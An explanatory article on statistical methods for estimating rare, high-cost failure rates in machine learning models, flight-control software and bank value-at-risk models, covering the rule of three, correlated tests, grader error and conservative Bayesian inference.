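# Testing Models for Rare, High-Cost Errors: Test Sets, Stress Tests and Acceptance Criteria

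## What a test set can say about rare, costly errors

Most mistakes made by machine learning models do little harm, as when a photo app takes one dog in a hundred for a cat. But a model that reads chest scans, steers a car or answers people in distress may go wrong once in 100,000 cases and do more damage in that one case than it does good in all the others together. Testing for rare, high-cost errors is the part of model evaluation that deals with such failures. Much of its methodology is older than machine learning, because surgeons, aircraft engineers and banks had long had to judge the risk of failures that had not yet happened.

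In the standard test, developers train a model on one part of their data and measure it on the rest, the held-out test set. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* presents this split as a simple trick that the whole field depends on. In its account, researchers can do whatever they like with the training set, and they rank their models on the test set.

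Loss is the cost a tester assigns to an output, which is zero if the output is right and large if the error does great harm. The deployment distribution describes which inputs a system will receive in use and how often. Expected loss is the sum of each possible outcome's loss multiplied by its probability in deployment, and it is the number a developer would most like to know before release. A held-out test set can stand in for deployment only under the IID (independent and identically distributed) assumption that test cases and deployment cases are drawn independently from the same distribution.

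When the assumption holds, the average loss on the test set is an unbiased and usually close estimate of the expected loss. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia give the standard guarantee for losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality. It states that the chance that an average over N cases misses the expected loss by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²N). *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses in Arabic* (2025) uses this formula to justify samples of 1,000 examples. At that size, the probability of a gap of more than 5 percentage points between the sample and the full dataset is at most 0.0135. A thousand cases is therefore enough for this level of precision when every error a classifier makes counts as 1.

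The guarantee assumes that no loss exceeds 1. If a single loss can be as large as B, the exponent shrinks by a factor of B². With a worst loss of 1,000,000, the formula requires about 1.8 trillion cases to estimate the average loss to within 1.

### A model with two kinds of error

Suppose a model makes an ordinary error in 1% of cases, each with a loss of 1, and a catastrophic error in one of every 100,000 cases, each with a loss of 1,000,000. Ordinary errors contribute 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 to the expected loss per case, and catastrophic errors contribute 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10. Catastrophic errors, which testers will almost never see, therefore account for 99.9% of the total expected loss of 10.01.

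Suppose an ordinary case has an average loss of 0.01 and one case in 100,000 is a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000,000, so that the true average loss is 10.01. A test set of 10,000 cases is large by most standards, but the chance that it contains no catastrophe is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or 90.5%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) includes the same value in a table of such probabilities. About nine in ten test sets of this size therefore give an average loss of about 0.01, a thousandth of the true value. Most of the others contain exactly one catastrophe, which raises the average to about 100, ten times too high. The estimate is unbiased, because its average over all possible test sets is 10.01, but no single test set of this size can give a value close to 10.

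Error bars don't reveal this risk either. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends that developers publish a standard error next to each score, computed from the spread of scores within the test set. That is good advice for ordinary benchmarks, but a test set with no catastrophes in it shows only the spread of the ordinary errors. The developer would publish something like 0.010, with a standard error of 0.001. The real standard error, including catastrophes, is about 32. Reducing it to 1 takes ten million cases, enough to contain around a hundred catastrophes.

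The same problem affects rankings. Another model that makes ordinary errors in 2% of cases and never makes a catastrophic one has an expected loss of 0.02, about 500 times lower than the first model's, but it would look worse on nine test sets out of ten.

### The rule of three

An average of 0.01 is a poor summary of a clean test. A better one is an upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at a stated confidence. Let p be the failure rate per case. The chance that n independent cases all pass is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

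- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996
- for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n independent tests without a failure. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson) credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published it in a medical journal in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some were claiming zero deaths, or even zero complications, in their series of keyhole operations.

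For the clean test of 10,000 cases, the rule gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, thirty times the true catastrophe rate. If catastrophes occurred at the upper bound and cost 1,000,000 each, the expected loss would be 300 per case. The test therefore gives an average loss of 0.01 per case and an upper bound of 300, while the true expected loss is 10.

A team can also use the rule to calculate how many cases it needs to rule out a given failure rate. With no failures allowed, Kaur gives 2,995 cases for the first rate and 299,572 for the second. The remaining figures are calculated.

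| Failure rate to rule out (95% confidence) | Cases needed with no failure | Cases needed with one failure | Chance that 10,000 cases come back clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 474,000 | 90.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | about 47.4 million | 99.9% |

The third column uses the same reasoning but allows one failure. The chance of at most one failure in n cases is (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1), and setting it to 0.05 gives p ≈ 4.74/n, which is more than half again as high as the bound for no failures. A team has to set the number of permitted failures before the test begins. If it plans 300,000 cases, sees one failure and then adds another 174,000, it gets a second chance to pass, and a model that fails at exactly 1 in 100,000 would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

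There is some dispute over whether the number of allowed failures should be zero. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) traces the habit of allowing a few failures to a fear of outliers, odd or defective test cases that count against the system even though it is not at fault. It proposes cleaning the test set first and then allowing no failures, so that nobody can blame the data for a fault in the system. For costly errors this seems better than allowing a few failures, though the result then depends heavily on how well the test set is cleaned.

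The bound is a worst case, so it is a poor forecast of the error rate. Quigley and colleagues suggest 2/(5n) as a best estimate after a test with no errors, which for 10,000 cases is 1 in 25,000. They also note that multiplying several such bounds together compounds the pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* similarly warns that 95% bounds can backfire in a decision calculation, where it is better to include everything already known about the risk and carry the full uncertainty through. The bound is still more useful for a release decision that depends on a single feared failure, because it shows how high the failure rate could plausibly be even though the test found no errors.

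### Test cases that do not match deployment

Every number so far assumes that the test cases come from the deployment distribution, and if they don't, adding more cases collected the same way won't fix the problem. Kaur shows this with a small construction in which all the failures fall in a region of inputs that users visit often but the test set hardly covers. However many cases the model then passes, the result places no upper limit on the failure rate in use. If the people who collected the test set in the two-cost example had filtered out blurred images, and the catastrophes happened only on blurred images, the catastrophe rate would be as unknown after 300,000 cases without a catastrophe as it was before testing.

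The size of the mismatch varies in practice. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a word-based measure, the benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, which they were designed to imitate. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022) identifies six assumptions that must hold for accuracy on IID data to be a reliable signal for real-world use, and matching distributions are only part of the list.

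Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that representative image test sets are implausible in many domains and that held-out testing has little statistical foundation. Their reasoning comes from survey research. Collectors of image datasets list classes and fill each one with whatever search engines and photographers supply. Pollsters call this quota sampling, and the selection within each class is not random. If an image's chance of being included correlates with the model's chance of classifying it correctly, the test average is biased. The strength of that correlation cannot be estimated from the sample, and adding images does not remove the bias. They cite one non-random survey of 250,000 people that was no more accurate than a random sample of 10.

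This objection is serious and seems largely right for image sets scraped from the web, but it does not extend to held-out testing in general. Goldman and Tsotsos concede that a random sample gives accurate measurements, and they give the example of every X-ray that a given hospital takes in a year, assuming that X-rays change little from year to year. They emphasize the number of possible photographs (at least 10^400, on a figure they quote), but that number does not matter here, since the tester samples from the images that actually arrive. Such sampling is feasible at scale. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that has drawn daily random samples from the site's traffic for over a year.

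The paper also draws stronger conclusions than its mathematics supports. A wide worst-case bound does not make a large error likely, yet the paper shows only that the bound for a non-random test set is uselessly wide and concludes that real estimates are "likely far away from the true performance". It also calculates that a tester would need to sample half of all possible images to get within 5 points of the true performance. That figure assumes a correlation of about 0.1 between selection and accuracy, but by the paper's own formula, the correlation cannot be that large when the sample is a tiny fraction of the population.

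Before a model is released, testers often have no stream of real inputs to sample from. If they test it on one hospital's X-rays, they must defend a further assumption to support a claim about other hospitals.

### Cases that are not independent

Test writers often generate many cases from one template or ask a dozen questions about one passage of text. A model that handles one of these cases tends to handle the others, so together they provide less information than the same number of independent cases. The usual correction is to divide the number of cases by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases in a cluster and r is the correlation between cases in the same cluster. The result is the effective sample size. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most such correlations fall between 0 and 0.20.

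Even small correlations within large clusters can greatly reduce the information in a test set. With 25 cases per template and r = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 300,000 error-free cases needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000 then provide only as much information as about 88,000 independent cases, which raises the upper bound on the error rate to roughly 1 in 29,000. The loss is larger on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that its standard error tripled when he accounted for clustering, which corresponds to a design effect of about 9 and leaves the information of roughly a thousand independent questions.

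Kaur cautions that the design effect is an approximation for variances. For a handful of rare failures, a team should report both the exact bound on the raw counts and a bound from a statistical model that includes the clustering. The failure rate also depends on whether the team counts prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, an earlier language model from Anthropic. Its model card reported harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. Users receive individual responses, but the card doesn't disclose enough to calculate the rate per response.

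### Labels and graders that err more often than the model

A person or program has to judge whether each output is a failure. When failures are rare, wrong judgments can outnumber the actual failures.

Some of the mistakes may be in the answer key. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took samples from fifteen popular benchmarks and checked by hand every question on which at least one leading model disagreed with the official answer. In four of the benchmarks, including the school-maths set GSM8K, the share of mislabelled or badly written questions was higher than the error rates reported for leading models. Developers had tended to retire such benchmarks once models scored around 95%, and to attribute the remaining errors to noise. Much of the remainder was noise, but some of the failures were real. Most of the models, which were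 current in January 2025, got a simple question about a pen and a cup of coffee wrong. A test set with 5% bad labels is useless for measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, and barely useful for measuring one of 1 in 100.

Automatic graders can also greatly overstate the rate of rare errors, because false alarms can outnumber real catastrophes. Suppose the two-cost model has a true catastrophe rate of 0.001%, and its grader catches every catastrophe but raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless outputs. In a million outputs, the grader flags all 10 catastrophic ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. About 99% of the flags are therefore false, and the apparent catastrophe rate is 0.101%, about a hundred times the real one. Dobi and colleagues do the same calculation for Pinterest with a true rate of 0.1%, where the same false-alarm rate makes about half the flags false. Medical screening has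 the same problem. In *The First Positive*, only 4.9% of positive results are true for a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000, even with a false-positive rate of 1 in 13,000.

A standard correction exists, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If f is the grader's false-alarm rate and s the share of real failures that it catches, then:

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies the same relation to the pass mark, adjusting the permitted failure rate to allow for the grader's errors. The algebra is sound but nearly useless at these rates. The grader would flag 0.1% of a flawless model's outputs and 0.101% of the two-cost model's. If the team's estimate of f is off by 1% of its value, the corrected catastrophe rate doubles or falls to zero. Estimating f that precisely would take roughly ten million harmless outputs with trustworthy labels.

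An easier way to deal with false alarms is for people to read the 1,010 flagged outputs. That won't reveal missed failures, because nobody reads the outputs the grader passed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that graded customer-transaction agents and caught about a fifth of the defect patterns. It concludes that without independent human labels, a flag rate of zero puts no bound on the true failure rate. If human labelling established that a grader catches 20% of failures, the rule of three would become 15/n, and ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would take 1.5 million clean cases instead of 300,000. To measure the catch rate, the team would first need to run the grader on a fair number of real catastrophes.

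### Finding failures, estimating their rate, bounding their cost

Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, argue that held-out testing discourages developers from looking for corner cases. Every example has the same weight, so the score depends mostly on common inputs. Every failure also has the same weight, so misreading a can on the road lowers a self-driving system's score as much as misreading a pedestrian. They want developers to borrow from software engineering, where testers write cases for the conditions they worry about. Theirs is a position paper, with no measurements of what developers do or neglect. Weighting errors by cost would easily answer part of the complaint, but the usual result in the two-cost example is still 0.01 with those weights, because they have no effect on a failure that is absent from the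 test set.

Testers therefore have to search for failures deliberately, which takes a different test set from measuring how often they occur. They pick the cases most likely to break the model, regardless of how often those cases occur in use. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) reports that random testing needs at least 1/ε episodes to give confidence that a failure rate is below ε. Its adversarial search found failures with 198 and 3,100 times fewer samples than random testing on its two tasks. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) looks for failures that a first, shallow round of testing missed. It chooses which prompts to run again without first estimating each prompt's failure rate.

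When a harm is very rare, observing it once is much more informative than a test with no harms. Kaur compares two hypotheses, a given harm rate and half that rate, on a test of 520 prompts. If the given rate is 1 in 100, a test with no harms is stronger evidence than one observed harm, by a factor of 1.4. If it is 1 in 100,000, one observed harm is stronger evidence by a factor of about 265. However, finding a failure does not establish how often failures occur in use. If 30 of 100 hand-picked cases fail, the failure rate in use could still be almost anything.

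To estimate a rate, the tester must know how likely each case was to enter the test. Plain random sampling meets this requirement but wastes most of its labels. In experiments on code-writing models, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that direct sampling with the same number of labels turned up no failures for most of the models tested. The alternative is importance sampling, in which testers draw failure-prone cases more often than they occur and then reweight the results. Pinterest's system, for example, gives posts with a high risk score a better chance of selection, then divides by that chance when estimating the rate.

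Bounding the expected cost of failures requires a clean or nearly clean random sample and a ceiling on the cost of a single failure. The ceiling must come from outside the test set. In the two-cost example, the bound of 300 depended on knowing that a catastrophe costs 1,000,000. If the worst catastrophe could cost 100 million, the same 10,000 clean cases would give a bound of 30,000. When losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are frequent enough to supply much of the average, there may be no defensible ceiling. When there is one, the length of the test depends on the acceptance criterion, which is the maximum risk, fixed beforehand, at which the system may be released. In the example, lowering the bound on catastrophic loss to 10 takes 300,000 clean cases, and lowering it to 0.01, level with the ordinary errors, takes 300 million.

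## Flight-control software and the one-in-a-billion requirement

Civil aviation has long required any catastrophic failure condition on a transport aircraft to have a probability below 10^-9 per flight hour, or one in a billion. In their guidance, regulators derive this figure from accident history. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, so regulators allow all systems together one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assume, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and give each a hundredth of the allowance.

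Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, translate the one-in-a-billion limit into a chance of about 0.1 that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft will suffer at least one such failure in 30 years. They consider this reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems. They also point out that the limit applies to equipment that wears out or breaks but not to software faults, so the programs that fly the aircraft have no number to meet. In their view, a regulator who treats every other risk quantitatively has no good reason to exempt software.

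By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that software meets the limit would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one test rig running continuously. Hours flown in service would not be enough either. The fleet in the example flies about 100 million hours in its 30 years, and even with no failures in that time, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 in 100 million per hour, thirty times the limit.

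### Why testing falls short

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, that software has a failure rate. Some engineers object that it has none, because it does not wear out and is either correct or incorrect from the start. Butler and Finelli accept that premise, but point out that a program receives inputs from an unpredictable environment and that a fault causes a failure only when certain inputs arrive. Failures therefore occur at random even though the fault is always there. If the probability of failure per input is p and the program receives K inputs per hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt).

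Butler and Finelli's requirement is a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10^-9 per hour. A flight-control system that reads its sensors ten times a second handles 360,000 inputs on such a flight, so p, the probability of failure per input, must be below about 2.8 × 10^-15. At that limit, the expected time to a first failure is 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years with one copy of the system on test. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that budgets rarely allow more than ten.

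Because developers usually fix the faults they find, they might try to shorten testing with a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to the failure rates measured as each bug is removed and extrapolates it to the corrected program. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, removing six bugs had cut the failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. According to the fitted curve, the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years (the match with the figure above is a coincidence). Across the experiment's six programs, finding the last bug would take from about 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the curve holds far beyond the data.

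Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern at much lower levels of reliability. After 40 failures in tests of a command and control system, the accumulated test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the estimate. Faults that cause frequent failures are found early, leaving those that rarely cause one. In data they cite on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, though most reliability growth models assume that it never does.

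Faster testing helps only systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a test takes a tenth of a second and the system receives one input a day, the million-year wait shrinks to 1.3 years. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so there is no idle time to skip. An emergency shutdown system in a nuclear plant is much easier to test, because it acts only on demand and its requirement is usually stated per demand. Showing that it meets a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 independent tests without a failure.

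### Independently written versions

Engineers protect aircraft against hardware faults by installing several computers and letting them vote. Identical copies of a program all contain the same bugs, so in N-version programming separate teams write separate programs to one specification. If three versions each failed once in 100,000 hours, and failed independently, two would fail together at a rate of 3 × (10^-5)^2, or 3 in 10 billion per hour. A majority vote would go wrong only in those cases, so the system would meet the one-in-a-billion limit. A team could establish each version's failure rate with 300,000 failure-free hours of testing, which would take about three and a half years on ten rigs.

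The versions' failure rates can be multiplied only if the versions fail independently. If just 1% of each version's failures coincided with a failure of another version, the vote would go wrong at a rate of at least 10^-7 per hour, a hundred times the limit. Some overlap is to be expected, since the teams work from the same specification and are likely to struggle with the same difficult cases. Ruling it out by experiment would mean running the versions together for billions of hours, which is the test the team was trying to avoid. Butler and Finelli conclude that no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence at these levels, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom. They add that the multiversion experiments of their time also count against it. Diverse versions may still make a system safer, but multiplying their failure rates is not justified.

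### The sceptic's even odds

Littlewood and Strigini also approach the problem through Bayesian inference, in which the assessor starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates (the prior) and updates it with the test results. Take a sceptic who begins with no information and treats all failure rates λ as equally likely:

- after t hours without a failure, the distribution of λ has density t·e^(−λt)
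- the chance of surviving a further s hours is the average of e^(−λs) over that distribution, which is t/(t + s)
- for s = t, the chance is 1/2

After a thousand failure-free hours, the sceptic therefore gives only even odds of another thousand. The chance of a failure in the next hour is 1/(t + 1) after t failure-free hours, so reducing it to one in a billion takes a billion such hours. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the limit, the sceptic again needs about 3 billion hours, because this prior gives the same result as the rule of three.

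A more optimistic prior shortens the test, but at these levels nearly all of the confidence has to come from the prior. Someone who believes in a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour after 10,000 failure-free hours must have believed in a rate very close to that before the test. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining tests with other kinds of evidence lets an assessor defend a higher level of reliability, but they do not think the increase is large enough. They conclude that engineers had no way to validate such requirements for complex software.

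### What certification relies on

Regulators still certify flight software, mostly on evidence about how it was made. The aviation standard DO-178C sets objectives for writing requirements, reviewing designs and code, and testing, with more objectives for software whose failure would do more harm. For the most critical software, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. This testing is very expensive, and there is little evidence of how much it improves safety. The standard gives no guidance on methods that predict reliability from development data, such as the rate at which developers find defects. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

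Engineers can also get evidence from analysis and system design. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that life-critical systems need formal mathematical verification, which is feasible only if engineers design for it from the start, with few interacting components whose failures are simple to model. A proof covers cases that no test will reach, but it can show only that the program matches its specification, which may itself be wrong.

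There is no agreed way to turn all this evidence into a probability. A team can follow every step of a demanding process without learning whether its software fails once in a million hours or once in a billion. Safety cases, in which the developer sets out a structured argument that one system is safe, are more direct but have the same problem. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for autonomous systems, describe the "calculus of confidence" as a research topic. They expect that in many situations assessors will address each source of doubt until they judge it insignificant, and then call the resulting confidence "adequate".

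A standard also has to work for every system it covers. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measurement is feasible in at least one meaningful case but not in all, so standards are unlikely to require it. Teams that could measure reliability may then miss chances to reduce risk because they aren't required to measure it. This argument seems right for systems that act on demand, but it doesn't help with a limit of 10^-9 per hour.

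### Conservative Bayesian inference

If process evidence justifies some confidence before testing, an assessor would like to count it without making up the rest of a prior. A full prior assigns a probability to every range of failure rates. When a test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior's exact shape, which nobody can defend in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, asks for much less. For a test without failures it works as follows:

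1. The assessor makes one partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than ε". Here ε is the engineering goal, which is stricter than the required rate p. Call the stated confidence θ.
2. Infinitely many priors fit the statement, and the method picks the one that gives the least confidence after the test. It places all of θ exactly at ε, the acceptable rate at which a clean test is least likely. It places the remaining 1 − θ just above p, the unacceptable rate at which a clean test is most likely.
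3. Bayes' theorem updates this two-point prior. After n failure-free tests, the odds that the system meets the requirement are θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε)), to a close approximation.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) work through an example with self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. The required rate p is that of American drivers in 2013, 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, and the engineering goal ε is one hundredth of that. An assessor who is 90% confident that the cars meet the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1. To reach 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, the test has to multiply the odds by 2.11. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2.11 (0.747) by p − ε gives 69 million fatality-free miles, compared with 275 million by the classical method.

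The table applies the formula to flight software, with a requirement of 10^-9 per hour and a goal of 10^-11 per hour. It includes the published levels of prior confidence and two more.

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Fatality-free miles, car example | Failure-free hours, flight software |
|---|---|---|
| Not used (classical method) | 275 million | 3.0 billion |
| 10% | 476 million | 5.2 billion |
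| 50% | 273 million | 3.0 billion |
| 90% | 69 million | 755 million |
| 95% | none | none |

A 90% prior saves three-quarters of the testing, a 50% prior saves almost nothing, and a 10% prior makes the test longer than the classical one. With a 95% prior, the assessor is confident enough before testing begins. The saving also depends on the gap between the goal and the requirement, and with a 90% prior it disappears when the required rate is less than about a third above the goal. Zhao and colleagues point out that no amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor's statement gives no reason to believe the rate is any lower than that.

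Even in the best case that still involves a test, flight software would need 755 million hours of testing, or 86,000 years on one rig. The method is far more useful for modest targets. With a requirement of 1 failure in 1,000 miles, a goal of 1 in 10,000 and a 90% prior, the formula gives about 830 failure-free miles instead of 3,000.

The assessor also has to justify the 90%. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest starting with the fraction of similar systems that passed similar verification and later proved free of safety faults. Failure-free simulation could then raise the figure, and some caution about the data should lower it. They expect simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings a car to a stop, to provide the strongest support, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. Justifying the figure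 still requires the conversion from process evidence to probability that certification lacks. The method reduces that conversion to a single number that other people can see and dispute, but someone has to supply the number, and most of the saving comes from it.

### When clean tests lower confidence

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. A correction for clustering, such as the design effect, needs an estimate of the correlation, and a series of tests with no failures provides very little information about how failures cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, therefore let the assessor state how much they doubt independence. Their model has two unknowns, the probability x that a test fails and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another. Tests are independent if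 λ equals x, and failures cluster if λ is higher. If λ = 1, every test has the same outcome as the first, so the chance of seeing no failures is 1 − x however many tests are run.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that passing more tests can eventually lower an assessor's confidence in a system. In its example, the assessor is 75% confident that the system fails on no more than 1 demand in 100,000, needs to show that it fails on no more than 1 in 10,000, and slightly doubts that test outcomes are independent. Tests passed without a failure at first raise the assessor's worst-case confidence that the system meets the requirement, but eventually they lower it. A system that failed independently once in 100,000 demands would have only a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing a million tests in a row. A system that just misses the requirement,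 but whose outcomes are perfectly correlated, would have a 99.99% chance of passing them all. The longer the run without failures, the more strongly it favors the second explanation over the first.

Even a very small doubt that test results are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on the probability of failure. After 100,000 clean tests of software that cannot be fault-free, Salako and Zhao's bound at 99% confidence is 4.7 × 10^-5 if the assessor is certain of independence, but 0.1 if the assessor has a prior belief of 0.35% in positive correlation. They call this a difference of four orders of magnitude, although it is a factor of about 2,100.

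Confidence does not decline in this way if the software might be faultless, because a faultless program also passes every test. Instead, confidence keeps rising toward a ceiling of about θ/(θ + φ), where θ is the prior belief that the program is faultless and φ is the prior belief in positive correlation. For θ = 70% and φ = 5%, the ceiling is 93%, so the assessor never reaches 95% confidence. This reasoning might apply to simple shutdown software. Salako and Zhao do not extend it to machine-learning-based driving software, which nobody can expect to be faultless.

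A few failures can help, because a mixture of passes and failures rules out perfect correlation. If the assessor's doubts are weak enough, a long clean run after a failure can bring confidence close to certainty, though each further failure greatly increases the testing required. These results all assume the worst prior that the assessor's statements allow. Salako and Zhao suggest only that the assessor has no evidence against this prior, not that anyone should hold it. The practical remedy is to collect such evidence, for instance by planting known errors to see whether the checker catches them.

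### Logs that leave out the type of failure

An assessor learns less from failures that are poorly recorded. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that checks a self-driving car's planned movements and allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but a coarse log might record only that it failed. The assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor's total failure rate is at most about 1 in 10 billion decisions.

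The missing detail can make a very large difference after a single failure, though it makes none if the log contains no failures. In one case, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence in some bound, and then fails once. An analysis that accounts for the type of failure requires about 10 trillion further correct decisions to restore the assessor's confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an analysis of the coarse log requires. That calculation assumes each type of failure has a rate of at least 10^-15. If the assessor can set a minimum only for the two types combined, no amount of further testing can restore that confidence.

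The results differ because an assessor who knows the type of failure can choose a worst prior under which an acceptable monitor would almost never fail in that way. The failure is then strong evidence of a bad monitor. With a coarse log, the assessor can't match the prior to the failure type, so the result is more optimistic, even though the prior is the worst one for the data available. Salako and Muhammad correct for this by repeating the calculation for every combination of failure types consistent with the log and keeping the lowest confidence.

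Their figures are illustrative, and they have not linked the monitor's error rate to accidents on the road. They also assume that someone has correctly judged every decision the monitor made. Judging a decision is hardest when the monitor intervenes, because the car brakes and a reviewer cannot tell from the log what would have happened otherwise.

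## Bank trading models and heavy-tailed losses

A bank's trading model is easier to check than a car's safety monitor, because the next day's prices show how much the bank gained or lost. Each evening the model forecasts value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days with its current positions. If VaR is $100 million, the bank should lose more than that on two or three of the year's 250 or so trading days. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of national regulators, agreed on rules that let a bank use its own VaR model to calculate how much capital it must hold against trading losses. A model that underestimates risk therefore lets the bank hold less capital, which saves it money until the losses occur.

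### The 1996 backtest

To discourage this, the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) requires banks to compare each day's result with the previous evening's forecast. A day on which the loss exceeds VaR is an exception. Every quarter, the bank counts the exceptions in the last 250 trading days, and the count puts its model in one of three zones:

- Green (up to four exceptions): the supervisor normally does nothing.
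- Yellow (five to nine): the multiplier that turns VaR into required capital rises from 3 to between 3.40 and 3.85, unless the bank can show that its model is sound.
- Red (ten or more): the multiplier rises to 4 almost automatically, and the bank must start improving the model.

Required capital depends on ten-day VaR, but the backtest uses one-day forecasts because a trading bank's positions change too much over ten days for a fair comparison. The Committee also warns that fee income can offset trading losses and hide a model's faults, so it urges banks to run a second backtest on the result they would have had if their positions had not changed.

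The Committee calculated how often models of different quality would produce each number of exceptions. The table groups its figures by zone.

| Share of days the model really covers | Expected exceptions in 250 days | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
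| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model leaves the green zone in about one year in nine, and over ten separate years it has a 68% chance of doing so at least once. A model with twice as many exceptions as it should have stays green 43.9% of the time. A model with three times as many stays green in about one year in eight, although its VaR is about a fifth too low if losses follow a normal distribution. The Committee acknowledges that no single cut-off makes it rare both to flag a correct model and to pass a bad one, so it added the yellow zone. Four years of data would reduce the 43.9% to about 10%, but a bank could then rely on a bad model for years before anyone acted.

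All these figures assume that an exception on one day does not make another more likely on the next.

### UBS in 2007 and 2008

According to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*, the Swiss bank UBS had 16 exceptions in the third quarter of 2007, its first since 1998, and Credit Suisse had seven. A correct model averages fewer than one per quarter. It would also have produced about 20 exceptions over the more than 2,000 trading days when UBS had none, but the backtest does not penalize too few exceptions.

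UBS's annual report for 2008, included in its *Registration Document* (2009), gives 29 exceptions for 2007 and 50 for 2008, or about one trading day in five. Exceptions made up about 3% of trading days from 1999 to 2008, and all of them fell in the last eighteen months. The backtest gave no early warning. The first exceptions came in the third quarter of 2007. When the Swiss banking regulator opened the investigation described in SFBC's *UBS Subprime Report* (2008), it asked whether, and if so why, UBS had recognised the extent of its exposure to subprime mortgages only in August of that year.

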